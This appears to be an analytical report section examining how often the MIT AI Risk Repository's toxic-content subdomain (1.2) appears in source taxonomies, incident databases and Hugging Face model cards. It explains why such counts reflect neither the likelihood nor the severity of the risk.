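The agreement figures that they do report are for deciding which documents to include. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records before screening the literature, and later on all the full texts that both of them read, a tenth of the total. These figures don't show whether two people would agree on placing false medical advice in 1.2 or 3.1.

A useful study would include many such borderline entries, since even careless coders would probably agree on how to classify a slur. It could report agreement for each pair of neighbouring subdomains as well as overall, because a high average across 24 subdomains could hide frequent disagreement about dangerous advice or sexual images.

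## How often do source taxonomies and incident records use the category?

In the 2024 preprint by Slattery and colleagues, 34% of the source documents have at least one entry in 1.2, compared with 33% in the 2026 journal version. The share of all entries that fall in 1.2 rose from 6% to 8% between the two versions.

| | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2026 | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
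| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 34% | 33% | 6% | 8% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| Whole domain | 71% | 70% | 16% | 14% |

Subdomain 1.2 now ties with 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) as the largest of the 24 subdomains by share of entries, but it ranks joint fourteenth by share of documents.

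### Counting the documents

In the journal article's supplement, 24 of the 72 source documents (33.3%) have a mark for 1.2, excluding two that supplied no entries. The share is similar for the 41 usable documents from the first release (14, or 34.1%) and the 31 added later (10, or 32.3%).

The 24 documents include three papers by Weidinger and colleagues and two releases of the MLCommons safety benchmark, each counted separately. Other teams with more than one document left toxic content out every time. Counting each series once gives 21 of 66, or 32%.

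Publication date makes a bigger difference. Of the 16 usable documents from 2022 or earlier, only two have an entry in 1.2, both by Weidinger and colleagues. Of the 56 from 2023 onwards, 22 do (39%). Ten of the 16 earlier documents do cover discrimination, which is part of the same domain. The most likely explanation is that they were written with other kinds of system in mind, such as software that scores loan applications, which can discriminate but can't produce abusive language. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made systems that write free text familiar to many more people.

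### Who includes toxic content and who leaves it out

Surveys of language models and generative AI usually include the category. Examples are Liu and colleagues on trustworthy language models, Hagendorff on the ethics of generative AI, and Nah and colleagues on ChatGPT. So do the safety benchmarks: both MLCommons releases, SafetyBench by Zhang and colleagues, and a safety assessment of Chinese models by Sun and colleagues.

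Several government bodies also have entries in 1.2: NIST in the United States, TC260 in China, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Britain's Government Office for Science. But a 2023 document from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has none.

Most work on catastrophic risk leaves out toxic content. Subdomain 1.2 has no entries from Hendrycks and colleagues on catastrophic AI risks, Shevlane and colleagues on extreme risks, Critch and Russell on risks to whole societies, or two reviews of the risks of artificial general intelligence. Toxic content falls outside the subjects these papers chose to cover, so its omission is little evidence of how serious these researchers think it is. The governance frameworks by Wirtz and colleagues (2020 and 2022) cover discrimination but not toxic content.

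Documents that cover many subdomains don't always include 1.2. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, including 1.2. But G'sell (2024) and Uuk and colleagues (2025) each cover 18 and omit it. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, by Bengio and colleagues, covers 11 and also omits 1.2.

A document without a mark may still discuss abusive content in an entry filed under another category. The 33% is therefore best read as the share of documents with a risk that the coders thought was mainly about toxic content. The share that mention the subject at all is probably higher.

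The marks also show that documents often cover one subdomain of the first domain without covering another. About 45 documents have entries in 1.1 (discrimination), and 26 of them have none in 1.2 (toxic content). Five documents cover toxic content but not discrimination, and three of those are safety benchmarks.

### Why the two measures diverge

The entry percentages for the seven domains add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the 1,506 entries that the coders could classify. The 8% for subdomain 1.2 is then about 120 entries from 24 documents, or roughly five per document. The 6% for subdomain 1.1 is about 90 entries from 45 documents, or two per document. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, and 8% could mean anything from 113 to 128 entries.

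The gap probably reflects differences in how authors divide risks into headings. Someone surveying AI risks can cover discrimination under one or two headings, but someone designing a safety test needs separate prompts for violent crime, self-harm, sexual content and so on, and therefore a heading for each. The coders file most of those headings under 1.2.

The same habit seems to explain why toxic content's share of entries rose while its share of documents stayed flat, because the newer documents split it more finely. In the first release, 6% of entries was about 40 to 50, from 14 documents, or around three each. If the coding of those documents hasn't changed, the ten newer ones must have supplied roughly 60 to 90 entries, or six to nine each.

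The share of entries is sensitive to single documents that list many hazards. If the team added one more benchmark with 20 hazards, all in 1.2, the share of documents would rise from 33% to 34%. The share of entries would rise from about 8% to about 9%, making 1.2 the largest subdomain by entries, although only one more group of authors had written about the subject. The share of documents is therefore the better measure of how widely people recognise toxic content as a risk of AI, while the share of entries is more useful for estimating how much material a filter for 1.2 will return.

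### Cause, timing and missing intent

The Causal Taxonomy adds some detail about what the entries describe. Slattery and colleagues give these figures for the 2026 version:

| | 1.1 Discrimination | 1.2 Toxic content |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 71% | 84% |
| Caused by humans | 13% | 9% |
| Other or unclear cause | 16% | 7% |
| Intentional | 2% | 9% |
| Unintentional | 78% | 26% |
| Intent unspecified, or both | 20% | 64% |
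| Before deployment | 16% | 5% |
| After deployment | 61% | 84% |
| Timing unspecified, or both | 23% | 11% |

A typical entry in 1.2 thus concerns a released system that produces harmful material for its users. This pattern is partly a result of how the category is defined, since a system has few users before release, and entries that attribute the harm to a person tend to go in the domain for malicious actors. The two figures of 84% therefore reflect where the coders drew the boundary as much as what authors believe.

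In subdomain 1.2, 64% of entries don't make clear whether the harm is intentional. That is more than twice the figure for the whole database (30%), and only the very small subdomain on AI welfare has a higher one. Entries on discrimination, by contrast, usually describe it as unintentional, for example because the training data left some people out. The most common combination in 1.2, at 57% of entries, is an AI system as the cause with intent left open.

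Safety benchmarks probably account for much of this. A test designer needs to say which replies are unacceptable, but not why a model would give them. The 2024 MLCommons benchmark, by Vidgen and colleagues, fits this explanation because all its classified entries are coded with AI as the cause, intent unspecified and timing after deployment.

Because many entries don't specify intent, a developer who filtered 1.2 for unintentional risks would get about a quarter of the entries and miss many others that describe the same accidents. The codes also can't reliably separate a chatbot that insults children because of its training data from one that a company built to be insulting. The first case requires a better model, while the second may require regulatory action. The figure describes how warnings are worded and doesn't show that the intent behind toxic output is usually unclear in practice.

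### Incident reports

Incident records reflect actual events more closely than taxonomies do, because somebody has to report that something happened. The AI Incident Database has counts by MIT subdomain for 988 incidents, using classifications that Simon Mylius generated automatically. The first domain accounts for 219 of these incidents (22%), fewer than malicious use (283) and system failures (261).

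The database's summary gives figures for only the five largest subdomains, and 1.2 isn't one of them. The fifth-largest has 84 incidents, so 1.2 can have no more than 84, or 8.5% of all incidents in the database. The same limit applies to 1.3. Subdomain 1.1 has 115 incidents, which leaves 104 others in the first domain. If all of those have a subdomain, 1.2 must have at least 20.

Even at the upper limit, toxic content (1.2) is clearly behind discrimination (1.1) among reported incidents, although it has more entries in the repository. This may be partly because incident reports have no equivalent of the finely divided lists in safety benchmarks. Another reason is that people have less cause to report a chatbot's offensive reply than a wrongful arrest, especially if they can close the chat.

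The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* charts incidents from the same database for 2015 to 2025. According to its summary, the proportion of first-domain incidents classed as 1.2 has increased since 2020, while the proportion classed as 1.1 has decreased. The summary doesn't give the size of either change.

This figure is a share of the incidents in one domain, so it could rise without any increase in toxic content. If reports of discrimination fell from 40 to 20 a year while reports of toxic content stayed at 20, toxic content's share of the two would rise from a third to a half. The domain's own share of all incidents may also be falling. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's current tracker page, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3) made up a growing proportion of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for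 around half of reported incidents. Some of those incidents involve sexual images of real people, which the repository's definitions put in 4.3, so a rise in what many readers would call toxic content can be recorded outside 1.2.

A language model pipeline from Arcola AI classified the incidents in the current tracker. The project says the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. It also warns that some misclassifications are likely to remain, that voluntary reporting makes the sample somewhat biased, and that readers should treat trends as indicative. It is therefore reasonable to believe the direction of the change in 1.2 without trying to quantify it.

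### What developers write about their own models

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked at the risks described by a third group, the people who build models. The researchers collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document that describes a model and, ideally, its limits. The researchers compared the risks in these cards with 967 entries from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

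Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's placeholder text. The 9,668 cards with real content in that section contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them by MIT subdomain. The model classified each risk three times, and they kept a category if it came up at least twice. The preprint of *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which included the repository's definitions and required one risk area per item. Rao and colleagues kept the human coders' labels for the repository's own entries.

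Exposure to toxic content made up 12% of the developers' risks, compared with 24% for unfair discrimination and 8% for unequal performance. (An earlier passage in the paper gives 8% for toxic content, but only 12% brings the three to the domain's total of 44%.) In the repository, toxic content makes up 6% or 8% of entries, depending on the version, so it seems to come up somewhat more often among developers than in taxonomies. The gap is much larger for the domain as a whole, which accounts for 44% of the developers' risks but 14% to 16% of the repository's entries.

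Rao and colleagues report that 27% of incidents fell in the first domain, while the figures on the AI Incident Database's own page work out to 22%. The two percentages are based on different numbers of incidents and different automated classifications, so a gap of a few points between collections shouldn't carry much weight.

I would be even more cautious about the 12%. Among cards with a risk section, 96% had a section identical to another card's, and Rao and colleagues deliberately counted repeats when they compared the three collections. They suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section, so a single warning about offensive output can be counted many times. Language models also make up 62% of the models on the site, which skews the count towards text-related risks.

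The accuracy of the sorting is also uncertain at the subdomain level. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository's entries, it matched the human coders 83% of the time, but the test covered only the seven domains. It is harder to choose between 1.1 and 1.2 for a warning such as "may produce biased or offensive text" than to recognise that it belongs in the first domain. Rao and colleagues also checked their list of 2,863 distinct risks by hand and found fewer than 1% misclassified. This is reassuring, but two people who share a reading of the definitions could still differ from the repository's coders.

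### Why a count measures neither likelihood nor severity

To find out how likely a chatbot is to expose someone to toxic content, a researcher would have to sample its conversations and divide the number with toxic replies by the total. None of these collections has that total, so they can't show how likely exposure is. If one reply in a million is abusive and a service sends a billion replies a day, it sends a thousand abusive replies daily, perhaps without a single incident report. A much rarer fault could produce a dozen news stories if it involved a celebrity.

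The collections count different decisions by different people. An entry means that an author thought a risk deserved a heading, an incident means that somebody submitted a report, and a mention in a model card means that a developer wrote or copied a sentence. Real danger may influence all three, but so do fashion, the author's subject and the format of the document. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or how risks interact.

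The counts don't reflect severity because every item counts once. An incident in which a chatbot swore at a customer counts the same as one in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* deals with severity separately, by rating the harm in each incident across ten categories. One of these, "Toxic and Malicious Content", differs from subdomain 1.2 because it rates a type of harm, so an incident from another subdomain can score highly on it. The tracker reports that harm in this category has become more severe over seven years, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year. Toxic material could be doing more damage, or people could have stopped reporting trivial cases, such as a rude chatbot, because they are no longer news.
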